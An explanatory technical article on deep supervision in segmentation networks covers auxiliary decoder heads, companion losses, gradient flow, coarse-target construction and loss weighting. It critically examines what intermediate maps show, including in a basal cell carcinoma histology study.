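# Deep supervision in segmentation networks and what intermediate decoder outputs reveal

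## What is deep supervision in a segmentation network?

Deep supervision is a way of training a neural network that scores the outputs of its middle layers as well as its final output. Image segmentation assigns each pixel of an image a class, such as "tumour" or "normal tissue", and the output is a segmentation map, which holds a class or a class probability for each pixel. A deeply supervised segmentation network therefore produces several maps, rough ones partway through and a fine one at the end. The technique is also called "intermediate supervision" or "auxiliary supervision" (Li, Wang and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision*, 2022).

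Engineers use deep supervision mainly because it makes networks easier to train. A person can also look at the rough maps from the intermediate decoder layers, but it is much harder to tell whether those maps show the network reaching its answer than to tell whether training went well.

### One image through the network

Many segmentation networks are based on *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015), a design for microscope images. An encoder shrinks the image into a coarse grid of features, and a decoder expands those features into a segmentation map. *Deeply Supervised UNet for Semantic Segmentation to Assist Dermatopathological Assessment* (Le’Clerc Arrastia, Heilenkötter and colleagues, 2021) trains a variant to find basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, in microscope slides of skin.

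Their network takes in a patch of 512×512 pixels, each with three colour values. The encoder has five blocks, and each one halves the width and height, so the grid shrinks from 512×512 to 256×256, 128×128, 64×64, 32×32 and finally 16×16, which is the bottleneck. As resolution falls, the number of feature channels rises. A feature channel is a grid of numbers that measure how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. In the original U-Net, the number of channels doubles each time the grid is halved. Each of the 256 positions at the bottleneck corresponds to a 32×32 square of the original patch and has a long list of numbers describing that square and its surroundings.

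The decoder enlarges the grid again, also in five blocks, which produce grids of 32×32, 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 512×512. Each block enlarges its input by interpolation, which adds positions but no detail. Skip connections supply the detail by copying encoder features into the decoder block of the same resolution. Convolutions, which compute each new value from a small neighbourhood of old ones, then combine the copied features with the enlarged ones. Only the first four decoder blocks have skip connections, because the encoder's first block already reduces the image to 256×256 and leaves no full-size features for the fifth to use.

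One step remains. In the original U-Net every pixel arrives at the end of the decoder with 64 numbers, one per channel, and a 1×1 convolution turns them into one score per class. It does this by taking a weighted sum of the 64 numbers, with the same weights at every pixel and without looking at neighbouring pixels. For two classes that comes to 128 weights. The result is the score map. A function called softmax then converts the scores $a_1, \dots, a_K$ at each pixel into probabilities that add up to one:

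$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a_j}}$$

A pixel with a score of 2 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue gets a tumour probability of about 0.88.

### How to score a segmentation map

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 10 of which are tumour, and a network marks 12 pixels, 8 of them correctly. It has missed 2 tumour pixels, wrongly marked 4 normal ones and correctly left the other 86 unmarked.

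Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between the predicted and true tumour areas divided by the total area that either covers, 8/14 or 0.57. Dice is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, 16/22 or 0.73. Sensitivity is the share of tumour pixels that the network found, 8/10 or 0.80. Specificity is the share of normal pixels that it left unmarked, 86/90 or 0.96.

These numbers are easy to misread. Dice is always at least as high as IoU for the same mask. In *A U-Net Improved Version for Crop and Weed Segmentation from Aerial Images*, Bunica-Mihai, Popescu and Ichim (2026) report an IoU of 0.899 and a Dice of 0.942 for their best network's masks of tobacco plants. Specificity makes any network look better than it is when the images are mostly empty. A network that marked nothing in the example above would have a specificity of 1. Sensitivity and specificity can also be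 computed over units larger than pixels. Le’Clerc Arrastia and colleagues compute them over whole sections of tissue, checking only whether the network found tumour somewhere in the section, so a map with inaccurate borders can still score well.

### What an auxiliary head adds

An auxiliary head repeats the decoder's last step at an earlier point. In the carcinoma network, a 1×1 convolution converts the 32×32 features of the first decoder block into a score map of the same size, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training compares this map with the correct segmentation, reduced to 32×32, and adds the discrepancy to the loss, the number being minimized. The later blocks are supervised the same way, each at its own resolution. Other teams enlarge the small map to the size of the input before comparing it. In both cases, the head branches off the path from image to final output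 and leaves that path unchanged.

The usual reason for adding an auxiliary head is the vanishing gradient. Training sends corrections backwards from the loss through every layer, and in a deep network they can fade before they reach the layers furthest from the output. An auxiliary head gives those layers a closer loss. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), a survey of the field, describes deep supervision as widely adopted for this purpose and for faster convergence. However, *SegMaFormer* (2026), which presents a network for medical volumes, reports no gain from it on small anatomical structures and warns that it may harm the learning of fine detail.

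The auxiliary heads are usually discarded after training, so users never see the intermediate maps. The retinal-vessel network in *LightVesselNet* (2026) has two such heads, each a single 1×1 convolution. They produce predictions at a quarter and half of the input's width and height during training and are removed afterward. Ren (2026), in *Morphology-Decoupled Segmentation for Multiple Tunnel Defects Under Complex Environments*, also discards two heads, and the steel-inspection network *DAMF-Net* outputs only its final prediction after training.

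Li and colleagues classify deep supervision designs partly by how the network uses its auxiliary predictions. In the simplest design, the auxiliary prediction does not contribute to the final output. Some networks combine predictions from several branches into the final one, and others feed a supervised prediction back into later layers, so both kinds still use intermediate predictions after training.

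### From image classifiers to medical volumes

Deep supervision began in networks that label whole images. In 2014 GoogLeNet added extra classifiers to intermediate layers, and in the same year Deeply-Supervised Nets made losses on hidden layers into a general method. According to the short history in *LION-DG* (2026), the method spread to dense prediction in 2015 with Xie and Tu's edge detector, which produces edge maps from several layers, and to object detection in 2017. In 2016, Dou, Chen and colleagues applied it to medical volumes in *3D Deeply Supervised Network for Automatic Liver Segmentation from CT Volumes*. Ten years later *SLIC-Former*, another liver network, still has three side heads. *DS2Net* (2025) lists transparency into the hidden layers among the method's original aims. By transparency, Li and colleagues mean only that an engineer can monitor the loss at each supervised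 layer during training.

Some early evidence comes from the liver network of Dou and colleagues. They attached auxiliary branches to the third and sixth of eleven layers, gave their losses starting weights of 0.3 and 0.4, and reduced those weights by 5% every ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A comparison network without auxiliary losses plateaued early in training, while the supervised one improved steadily. In leave-one-out tests on 20 CT scans, deep supervision lowered the volumetric overlap error, which is 100% minus IoU, from 7.68% to 6.27%. After a separate step that refined the contours, the gap narrowed, with errors of 5.64% without deep supervision and 5.37% with it. The evidence for easier training is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for a better final segmentation is weaker and comes from a small set of scans. Dou and colleagues also averaged the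 branch predictions with the main prediction to start the refinement step, but they did not use the branch maps to study how the network found the liver.

### Two meanings of "where"

Someone who asks where a segmentation network localises its decision may want to know at which layer the segmentation takes shape, or which pixels in the image led the network to label a region as a tumour.

Researchers usually study how features change with depth by training a probe, a small classifier, on the features of a finished, frozen network. Alain and Bengio put a linear probe on each layer of deep image classifiers and found that the classes become easier to separate with depth. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites this result but notes that a probe's accuracy depends on how powerful the probe is as well as on what the layer contains, and that researchers have not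 agreed on how to fix this.

*Med-SegLens* (2026) examined the encoder of a brain-tumour segmentation network trained on scans of children. The study broke the activity of early, middle and late layers into separate features and measured where in the brain each feature was active. Early features were diffuse and followed the edge of the brain, while features from the middle layers responded more to the inside and boundary of the tumour. This is only one network, but it suggests that decoder maps give an incomplete picture of what happens at each depth, because part of the shift from brain outline to tumour happens before the first decoder block produces any output.

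Attribution methods identify evidence in the image by scoring parts of the input by how much they contributed to an output. Attribution for segmentation has its own literature, which includes the 2020 adaptation of gradient-weighted class activation mapping by Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers and *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026).

A bright region in an intermediate map shows that the features at that block are already enough for a very simple layer to label that location correctly. It doesn't show which parts of the image the network used as evidence, though the two meanings are easy to confuse because a map of the evidence would also be a picture with bright regions. If a network recognises the liver partly by the ribs beside it, an early map would still be bright over the liver and dark over the ribs, because the head that produces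 the map is trained to label the liver.

### What recent papers claim

Papers in 2026 still present deep supervision as a way to make networks understandable. In *CiUNet*, which describes a network for segmenting abdominal organs in CT scans, Dong and Chen (2026) write that auxiliary heads strengthen "intermediate feature interpretability" and help with the model's "black-box nature." They tested this with an ablation, comparing versions of the network with and without the heads on 12 test scans. The best version with the heads reached a mean Dice of 83.72% in 204 epochs, against 83.54% in 273 epochs without them. Its boundary error, the distance that 95% of boundary points stay within, was slightly worse, at 12.13 mm against 11.26 mm.

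All of these figures describe the final output. Dong and Chen do not score any of the auxiliary maps, and their experiment provides no evidence about interpretability. They also tried a head nearer the bottleneck but dropped it because it hurt overall performance. Dropping it was sensible for accuracy, but it removed the map that would have been most informative about the early stages.

Bunica-Mihai and colleagues make a similar claim for their crop and weed network. They write that auxiliary heads on each of its three decoder blocks force the intermediate layers to learn "semantically meaningful features", with coarse blocks capturing the overall vegetation and finer ones refining the position of the crops. This is plausible, and they could easily have checked it by looking at the heads' output maps, but they discard the heads after training and show only final masks. Their experiments compare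 several encoders but never include a version without deep supervision, so the results don't isolate the effect of the heads.

Other papers make more modest claims for deep supervision. *HyTC-Net*, on cloud detection, says that extra losses ensure the network's intermediate layers "possess semantic segmentation capabilities", which nearly restates what the losses train those layers to do. *Attention-enhanced segmentation network for automated cerebral microbleed detection and burden assessment* makes the most modest claim. It gives training stability and gradient flow as the main purpose and expects at most incremental gains in the final segmentation.

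"Interpretable" covers three questions here, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The first is whether the intermediate map is accurate, which anyone who keeps the heads can check by scoring the map against the correct segmentation with Dice or IoU.

The accuracy of an intermediate map doesn't show whether the network uses the information in it. In the plain design, the later blocks receive the features from which the head computes the map, along with new detail from the skip connections, but not the map itself. They could in principle build the final segmentation from information the head doesn't use. To find out, researchers have to intervene by changing the internal features and observing whether the output changes with them.

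Even if the map is accurate and its underlying features drive the final output, it shows only where the tumour is, not whether colour, texture or the surrounding tissue led the network to mark that spot.

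## How does an auxiliary loss make an early decoder block produce a segmentation?

Ordinary training scores only the final output, so the features of an early decoder block can take any form that the later blocks can use. An auxiliary loss also requires that a very simple layer be able to turn those features into a rough segmentation, so training has to change the features until the layer can do this.

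### Companion losses

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, attached a classifier to every hidden layer of an image-labelling network and added its error, which they called a companion loss, to the error at the output. Each companion classifier gives roughly the answer that the network would give if it stopped at that layer. In simplified notation, training minimises

$$F = P + \sum_{m=1}^{M-1} \alpha_m \max(0,\; q_m - \gamma)$$

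where $P$ is the loss at the output layer, $q_m$ is the companion loss at hidden layer $m$, and $\alpha_m$ is its weight.

The threshold $\gamma$ switches a companion loss off once the loss falls to $\gamma$ or below. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, a companion loss of 0.7 adds 0.2 times its weight to the total, and a companion loss of 0.4 adds nothing. Lee and colleagues wanted satisfactory hidden layers and the best possible output, and they report that the companion terms often fall to zero during training. They also describe an optional decay that shrinks $\alpha_m$ during training, regardless of how well the hidden layers perform. At epoch $t$ of $N$, the printed rule multiplies the weight by $0.1 \times (1 - t/N)$. If applied every epoch, this rule would make the companion losses negligible almost immediately.

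The threshold switches a companion loss back on if it rises above $\gamma$ again, so the hidden classifiers stay about as good as $\gamma$ requires. With the decay, training stops correcting a hidden classifier once the weight on its loss reaches zero, but the features it depends on keep changing, so its output could be worse at the end of training than halfway through.

Lee and colleagues list "transparency" first among the aspects of deep networks they set out to study. They use the word to mean that each hidden layer gets direct feedback about how well its features separate the classes. Their evidence that a person would find the features clearer is weak. They displayed the strongest 30% of first-layer activations for ten images, one per class, and judged the result "more intuitive" than the same display from an ordinary network.

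They also give a theoretical argument that the extra losses should not conflict with the main one. In Lemma 1, they prove that if an early layer already solves the task to within $\gamma$, then some setting of the later layers solves it equally well, because every later layer can copy its input unchanged and the network can reuse the early layer's classifier. They point out that the converse need not hold, since a network can reach a low final loss with early features that separate the classes badly, provided the later layers separate them.

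The lemma is weaker than it looks, because the paper defines each layer as ending with a pooling step. Pooling merges neighbouring values, so filters that copy their input would still not pass it on unchanged. The lemma also shows only that a good early solution can be extended, whereas the rest of the analysis needs the best weights for the output to be the best weights for the companion losses as well. Lee and colleagues assume this, calling it "not unreasonable", and describe the whole analysis as "somewhat loose". They derive a large gain in training speed from it by dividing one upper bound on the error by another, but a ratio of upper bounds does not show how the actual errors compare.

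In a segmentation decoder, the later blocks can't produce an accurate outline just by copying an early block's map. If the first block of the basal cell carcinoma network produced a perfect 32×32 map and the later blocks passed it on unchanged, the final 512×512 map would consist of square tiles 16 pixels wide. The tumour would be in the right place, but the later blocks would still have to use detail from the skip connections to draw its border correctly.

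### Two routes for the gradient

Number the decoder blocks from 1, next to the bottleneck, to $B$, the last. Block $b$ has features $h_b$, and its head turns them into a map of probabilities $p_b$, which training compares with a target $y_b$. The total loss is a weighted sum:

$$L = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b\, \ell(p_b, y_b)$$

The gradient at the first block tells training how a small change in $h_1$ would change this total. The features $h_1$ affect the loss by two routes, through the second block and through their own head, so the gradient has two terms:

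$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_1} = \left(\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_2} \;+\; w_1\,\frac{\partial \ell(p_1, y_1)}{\partial h_1}$$

The term on the left comes back through the later blocks and carries the gradients of their auxiliary losses and the final loss. Each block multiplies it by another matrix, so it can shrink. The term on the right passes through only one 1×1 convolution.

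Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, used this difference to decide where to put an auxiliary branch in an image classifier. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers for 10 to 50 steps, found that the average gradient had dropped below $10^{-7}$ at the fourth layer, and attached the branch there. Layers 1 to 4 then received gradients from both losses, while the later layers received them only from the main loss and the branch only from its own. The gradients in the early layers became much larger.

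In a U-Net, a skip connection links the first encoder layers almost directly to the end of the decoder, even though they are far from the output along the full path through the bottleneck. The bottleneck and the first decoder blocks have no such shortcut, which is a reason to put auxiliary heads on the early decoder blocks.

A single position shows how the two terms combine. Suppose that block 1 has only two channels, with values $h_1 = (1, 2)$, and that the position lies inside a tumour. The head's score for tumour minus its score for normal tissue is the first channel minus the second, which is −1, so softmax gives a tumour probability of 0.27. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities, the gradient from the head is

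$$w_1\,(p - y)\,d$$

where $y = 1$ because the position is tumour, and $d = (1, -1)$ contains the head's weights for tumour minus its weights for normal tissue. With $w_1 = 0.5$ this comes to (−0.37, 0.37). Suppose that the gradient from the later blocks is much weaker, say (−0.03, −0.01).

Training moves against the gradient. With a step size of 1, the gradient from the later blocks alone would change the features to (1.03, 2.01) and leave the tumour probability at 0.27. Adding the gradient from the auxiliary loss changes the features to about (1.40, 1.64) and raises the probability to 0.44. Real training adjusts the weights that produce the features, not the features themselves, and averages over many positions, but it pushes the features in the same directions.

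### One direction out of 256

In this example, the head's gradient raised one channel by 0.37 and lowered the other by the same amount, so their sum stayed at 3. Further steps on the auxiliary loss wouldn't change the sum either, because the head uses only the difference between the two channels.

The same holds for a block with 256 channels. For two classes, a 1×1 head computes a tumour score $u \cdot h + a$ and a normal score $v \cdot h + c$, where $u$ and $v$ are lists of 256 weights. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores:

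$$p_{\text{tumour}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[(u - v)\cdot h \,+\, a - c\right]}}$$

The 256 numbers therefore affect the map only through their position along a single direction, $d = u - v$. The features can move any distance along the 255 directions perpendicular to $d$ without changing the map. With $K$ classes, the head uses at most $K - 1$ directions, so even a network that separates ten organs leaves at least 247 of the 256 free.

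"Free" here means free of the auxiliary loss. The later blocks receive all 256 channels, and the final loss can shape any direction those blocks use. The auxiliary loss may also disturb the other directions as a side effect, since changing a filter to improve one position alters the features everywhere.

An early map therefore shows a very small part of what the block contains. The block could encode the tumour's outline, its texture and the type of tissue around it in the other 255 directions without changing the map.

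### Why a small head changes the encoder

Training can lower an auxiliary loss by turning the head's direction $d$ towards one that already separates tumour from normal tissue, or by changing the network's features so that such a direction exists. Training a probe on a frozen network changes only the direction. Because training with an auxiliary loss changes the features too, a good map from the auxiliary head does not show that a network trained without that loss would have a readable segmentation at that depth.

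The smaller the head, the more of the segmentation the earlier layers must compute. A 1×1 head only takes a weighted sum of the channels at each position, so if recognising a tumour depends on the surrounding tissue, earlier layers must already have gathered that information into each position's features. A weighted sum also cannot separate some patterns of channel activity. For example, if tumour positions are those where exactly one of two channels is active, no weighted sum distinguishes them from positions where both or neither are active. The loss will stay high until earlier layers compute features that make this separation possible.

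Most of those earlier layers belong to the encoder. Only one decoder block, with a few convolutions, separates the encoder from the first auxiliary head, so the auxiliary gradient soon reaches the bottleneck and, through the skip connection, the encoder block of the same resolution. The heads add very few parameters. *ADS_UNet* (Yang, Dasmahapatra and Mahmoodi, 2023) added heads throughout a U-Net with 31.04 million parameters, which raised the total to 31.06 million.

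A larger auxiliary head can compute more of the output itself. Wang and colleagues gave their auxiliary branch a convolutional layer and several fully connected layers because they found the early features "very noisy" and a simple classifier did poorly on them. The extra layers make sense if the goal is a useful training signal, but they make it harder to tell what the block contains, because a good output may reflect computation in the branch.

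### What the early map is compared with

Networks that enlarge the early map to match the mask can do so before or after applying the head. *BRAVE-NET* (Hilbert, Madai and colleagues, 2020), a network for brain arteries, enlarges the features of each intermediate block to full size and then applies the head. The network for bone tumours on X-rays in *Integrating Local Detail and Global Context* (Uddin, Sarmun and colleagues, 2026) applies the head first and then enlarges the score map. With ordinary interpolation, both orders give the same scores because both steps are weighted sums, but enlarging first takes far more memory because it enlarges hundreds of channels instead of one or two.

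In *Every Annotation Counts*, Reiß, Seibold and colleagues shrink the mask to match the early block's output rather than enlarging the output to match the mask. If the features form a 10×10 grid and the mask has 100×100 pixels, enlarging makes the features at each position account for a 10×10 patch of the mask. They argue that this is the job of the whole decoder, and that it burdens the early features with spatial detail that may be of no use at that stage.

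There are several ways to shrink it, and their results differ for small structures. For example, a straight blood vessel 4 pixels wide that runs down through a column of 16×16-pixel cells covers 64 of the 256 pixels in each cell, or 25%.

| Rule for the coarse target | Target for each cell | Vessel after enlarging to full size | Dice against the true mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest pixel | vessel or background, depending on which pixel the rule samples | 16 pixels wide, or absent | 0.4 or 0 |
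| Majority | background | absent | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | absent at a cut-off of 0.5 | 0 |
| Maximum | vessel | 16 pixels wide | 0.4 |
| Multi-label | vessel present, background present | 16 pixels wide | 0.4 |

Majority voting deletes the vessel. Taking the maximum marks a cell as vessel if any pixel in it is vessel, which makes the vessel 16 pixels wide instead of 4. The overlap in each row of pixels is 4, so Dice is 2 × 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.4. If the vessel straddles the border between two columns of cells, the maximum marks both, the width becomes 32 pixels, and Dice drops to 0.22.

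These figures are for a head that reproduces its target perfectly, so an early map can score only 0.4 even when the block has located the vessel as well as a 16-pixel grid allows. A blank map from a head trained on majority targets can be equally misleading, because a reader might conclude that the network hadn't yet found the vessel at that depth when training had taught the head to leave it out.

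Averaging keeps more information than majority voting, because a target of 0.25 still shows that the cell contains some vessel. It is also closely related to enlarging the map. If each cell's probability is copied to all 256 of its pixels, the average cross-entropy over those pixels equals the cross-entropy against the averaged target. Smooth interpolation makes the two losses differ a little. This similarity may be why Yang and colleagues found neither method consistently better when they compared averaged masks with enlarged features on three sets of tissue images. Enlarging had a higher mean IoU (IoU averaged over all classes) on two of the sets, by 0.51 and 0.16 points, and a lower one on the third, by 1.01. It needed 14.0 GB of graphics memory, compared with 5.6 GB for averaging.

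Reiß and colleagues use multi-label targets. They take the maximum within each cell separately for each class, including the background, so a cell that contains both vessel and background counts as both. The head then predicts whether each class is present, rather than choosing one class. No class disappears from the target, however small its area, but the target doesn't record how much of the cell each class fills. The single-direction picture also doesn't fit these heads, because each class has its own score, computed after a small non-linear layer. Reiß and colleagues did not compare multi-label targets with majority, average or nearest-pixel ones, so their results don't show how much the choice of target contributes.

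Yang and colleagues measured how many labels become incorrect when masks are shrunk. At a factor of 16, the share was 10% for colon glands, 20% for breast cancer tissue and 60% for cell nuclei, which are much smaller. At a factor of 2, it was only 5% for nuclei. With only two classes, a majority label can't be wrong for more than half of the pixels it covers, so the 60% probably counts every pixel in the reduced mask that contains both nucleus and background.

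### How much each loss counts

The weights $w_b$ decide how strongly training favours a readable early map over other goals. For a decoder with four supervised outputs, common choices give these shares of the total:

| Scheme | Coarsest map | Second | Third | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Halved at each coarser level | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
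| Half on the final output, the rest shared equally | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Bone-tumour network | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

Halving reflects the view that coarse targets are the least reliable. Hilbert and colleagues put half of the weight on the final output simply to emphasise the prediction that matters. Uddin and colleagues argue instead that coarser blocks should get more of the auxiliary weight, because blocks near the output already receive strong gradients. But they also multiply the whole auxiliary loss by 0.4, so their coarsest map ends up with the same 7% share that halving would give it.

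Yang and colleagues learned the loss weights during training, starting from equal values. At first they set no limits on the weights, and within a few epochs one block held nearly all of the weight. In the deeper networks, the loss at the coarsest level also went up, which means that its map was getting worse. They then set a minimum weight, which keeps each weight between 0.1 and 0.6 when five blocks are supervised. By the end of training, the largest weight was on the full-size output for nuclei, on the half-size map for glands, and on a map reduced eightfold for breast tissue.

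They interpret a large weight as a sign that the block's features are important for the task. But when training can adjust the weights of a sum of losses, it can also reduce the sum by moving weight onto whichever loss is already smallest. The nuclei result fits this explanation well, since coarse targets for nuclei are mostly mixed cells and hard to match. I would not take learned weights as evidence of the depth at which a network segments the image.

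### Gains in accuracy

Several teams have trained the same network with and without deep supervision. The table gives the accuracy of the final segmentation in per cent.

| Study | Images | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reiß and colleagues | retinal fluid, 12 labelled scans | mean IoU | 35.4 | 43.0 |
| Reiß and colleagues | retinal fluid, all labelled scans | mean IoU | 62.1 | 65.8 |
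| Yang and colleagues | colon glands | mean IoU | 86.9 | 88.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | breast cancer tissue | mean IoU | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | cell nuclei | mean IoU | 80.1 | 81.2 |
| Hilbert and colleagues | brain arteries, own patients | Dice | 92.8 | 92.7 |
| Hilbert and colleagues | brain arteries, outside data | Dice | 71.0 | 71.9 |

Reiß and colleagues, who worked with very few labelled scans, reported the largest gains. They repeated each comparison on ten random splits of the data, and deep supervision raised the average by 3.2 to 7.6 points, depending on the number of labelled scans. Results varied by 4 to 8 points between splits, so the gain on any one split is uncertain, but the average rose at all five training-set sizes. Deep supervision also helped in seven of eight comparisons on scans from two other manufacturers' machines. In the paper's supplement, they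 varied which decoder levels received a different extra loss, based on labels for whole images, and using all of the levels worked best.

Deep supervision has only a small benefit with more data and stronger networks. In Hilbert and colleagues' study of 264 patients, it barely changed Dice, while a second encoder path that covered a wider area of the brain helped more. The 2026 results from Dong and Chen and from *SegMaFormer* are consistent with this. Uddin and colleagues tested the other parts of their bone-tumour network by adding them one at a time, but they never removed deep supervision, so we can't tell how much it contributed to their Dice of 0.896.

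When deep supervision improves accuracy, the gain may come from combining several output maps rather than from better intermediate features. Yang and colleagues' full system trains four U-Nets of increasing depth and combines them, and each U-Net's output is the sum of the maps from all its supervised blocks. On breast tissue, the system scored 61.05 with deep supervision and 60.76 without. When they kept deep supervision but took each U-Net's output from only the block with the largest weight, the score was 60.10, lower than without deep supervision. The gain in that experiment therefore seems to come from combining the maps. In another version of the system, without the component that rescales the skip connections, deep supervision lowered the score by 0.57.

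A gain in final accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the intermediate maps are meaningful. An extra loss can help by strengthening weak gradients or by discouraging the network from memorising its training images, and neither effect requires an accurate map. Wang and colleagues describe their auxiliary loss as mainly a form of regularisation, a constraint that helps a network do well on new images. They let the loss's weight decay towards zero and removed the branch before testing, and the classifier's error rate was still about one percentage point lower than a comparison network's. In the nuclei images, most grid cells in the coarsest target mixed nucleus and background, so even a perfect coarse map would have shown the nuclei poorly, yet the final segmentation improved by 1.1 points.

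Early decoder blocks probably learn something useful from the segmentation targets themselves, at least when labels are scarce. Reiß and colleagues also applied a clustering loss, which uses no labels, to every decoder level instead of only the last. This lowered accuracy on the test images in four of five settings and left it unchanged in the other. If extra losses helped only by shortening gradient paths, this one should have helped too.

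## How accurate are early maps that were trained directly?

The direct way to judge an early map is to score it, but few teams do this. Most use only the finest head after training, as in the brain-tumour network *3D-EMCAD* (2026). Le'Clerc Arrastia and colleagues kept all five heads of their basal cell carcinoma network and tested each on the same tissue. The first head did almost as well as the last, though the test was easy for a coarse map to pass.

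### The carcinoma study

The team collected 650 microscope slides holding 3,443 sections of skin. Two dermatopathologists outlined the tumours on 100 of the slides. Outlining the rest would have taken too long, so each section on those slides has only a yes-or-no label.

| Part of the data | Slides | Sections with tumour | Sections without | Tumours outlined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 85 | 188 | 209 | yes |
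| Validation I | 15 | 53 | 31 | yes |
| Validation II | 229 | 392 | 608 | no |
| Test | 321 | 1,119 | 843 | no |

Most skin on these slides is healthy, so tumour-free pixels outnumbered tumour pixels by 78 to 1 in the patches cut from the training slides. The team reduced the ratio to about 17 to 1 by repeating patches that contained tumour, the supporting tissue around it, or structures that resemble it.

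The loss also concentrates on difficult pixels. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to a pixel's correct class, the focal loss used here is

$$-(1-p)^2 \log p$$

Ordinary cross-entropy is the same formula without the squared factor. Its loss for a pixel at $p = 0.5$ is about 7 times its loss for a pixel at $p = 0.9$. With the focal loss, the ratio is about 160, so large areas of plainly healthy skin contribute very little to training.

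The total loss is the unweighted sum of the focal losses on the five maps. The team tried other weights and saw no improvement. Equal weights give the coarsest map a fifth of the total weight, while halving the weight at each coarser level would give it 3%. If each map's loss is averaged over its pixels, as is common, one cell of the 32×32 map counts as much in training as 256 pixels of the final output.

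To classify a section, the team combined the maps of overlapping patches into a heatmap of tumour probability, kept the areas above 0.60, and discarded every connected region smaller than 5,120 square micrometres. If any region remained, they classified the section as tumour. They chose both thresholds on the validation data, using a score that favours sensitivity.

### Results from each block

The team then repeated the procedure with a heatmap built from each decoder block in turn. The number of wrong sections in the last column follows from the accuracy.

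| Decoder block | Grid | Accuracy | Wrong sections out of 1,962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 0.9612 | 76 |
| 2 | 64×64 | 0.9633 | 72 |
| 3 | 128×128 | 0.9633 | 72 |
| 4 | 256×256 | 0.964 | 71 |
| 5 (final output) | 512×512 | 0.964 | 71 |

The coarsest map gets five more sections wrong than the final output, out of 1,962. It might have done slightly better with its own thresholds, since the team reused the ones selected for the final output. They report that the marked area was right at the limit in the sections that went wrong.

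Stopping after the first decoder block also cut the time to process a slide from about 30 seconds to 20. The reduction is modest for dropping four of the five decoder blocks, probably because most of the network's layers come before them. The encoder is ResNet34, a standard image-classification network with 33 convolutional layers. The first decoder block adds two more, and the other four add only eight.

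Le’Clerc Arrastia and colleagues conclude that in the first block's map "the model knows where the tumor is if there is any". They add that each later block supplied more detail but "did not add or remove any tumor content". Both statements are about the tumor's position and extent, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

### Does the first map show where the tumour is?

Suppose the only tumour in a section is a square nest 320 pixels wide, or 20×20 cells of the coarse grid. At the magnification used, a pixel is roughly 1 µm wide, so the area threshold of 5,120 µm² is about 20 coarse cells. An early map that marked only a quarter of the nest would cover 100 cells, which is above the threshold, so the section would count as correct. It would also count as correct if the map marked a square of the same size right beside the nest, even though the Dice would be 0.

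The threshold also removes the objects that a coarse map shows least accurately. Suppose an ideal early head marks a cell when tumour fills more than half of it. If square nests of different sizes each lie 4 pixels off the grid in both directions, the map shows each nest as a square of the right size, 4 pixels out of place in both directions.

| Width of nest | Best Dice of the early map | Area | Large enough to count in the section test |
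|---|---|---|---|
| 320 pixels | 0.98 | 102,400 µm² | yes |
| 80 pixels | 0.90 | 6,400 µm² | yes |
| 32 pixels | 0.77 | 1,024 µm² | no |
| 16 pixels | 0.56 | 256 µm² | no |

So for compact nests, the test mostly compares the blocks on objects that all of them can represent. In three of the team's published heatmaps, the largest regions are about 38,000, 64,000 and 510,000 µm², between 7 and 100 times the threshold. A 32×32 map is unlikely to miss tumours of that size.

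Thin tumours are harder to capture in an early map. A strand 7 pixels wide and 800 long covers 5,600 µm², which is large enough to count. But if it runs straight down the grid, it never fills half of any cell, so an early head trained on majority targets would leave it out, as with the 4-pixel blood vessel described earlier. One subtype in the study, sclerodermiform carcinoma, grows in thin strands, and the team notes that segmenting it exactly can be quite challenging. They don't report each block's results by subtype or specify how they shrank the masks, so it's hard to say how many such tumours the first map misses.

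The claim that later blocks add and remove nothing rests on looking at a handful of patches from the 15 slides of Validation I. These slides have outlined tumours, and the team had already computed IoU on them to choose between training epochs. They could have tested the claim better by scoring all five maps the same way, or by counting the tumour regions that appear in only one of the first and last maps, but the paper reports neither comparison.

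There is some evidence that the early maps locate tumours correctly. A dermatopathologist examined the heatmaps chosen for illustration and found that they marked all the tumour and nothing else. Those heatmaps came from the full network, but the first head was trained on coarser versions of the same outlines, and in the published patches its maps differ from the final ones only in resolution and border detail. The first map therefore probably marks large tumours in roughly the right place. A single yes-or-no label per section isn't enough to tell whether it finds every separate nest.

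One of the team's models first labeled every test section, and the dermatopathologists then changed the labels they thought were wrong. The team calls this a blind study because the test sections had no labels while the models were being trained. But a person correcting suggested labels tends to miss some errors, and the networks are likely to share those errors. If 1% of the labels were wrong in this way, that would be 20 sections, four times the gap between the first block and the last. The bias probably raises the measured accuracy of all five blocks together, so it matters more for the 96% figure than for the comparison between blocks.

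### Was deep supervision decisive?

The paper's conclusion calls deep supervision "the decisive factor for improving the final performance". Its own results point to the encoder instead.

| Network | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with its usual encoder | 0.916 | 0.972 | 0.842 |
| U-Net with ResNet34 encoder | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.960 |
| The same, with deep supervision | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.965 |

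Changing the encoder removed about 99 false alarms but added about 18 missed tumour sections, so the total fell by about 82 errors. Deep supervision removed about 12 more. A third ResNet34 version, which merges the maps of all the blocks into one output, scored 0.959.

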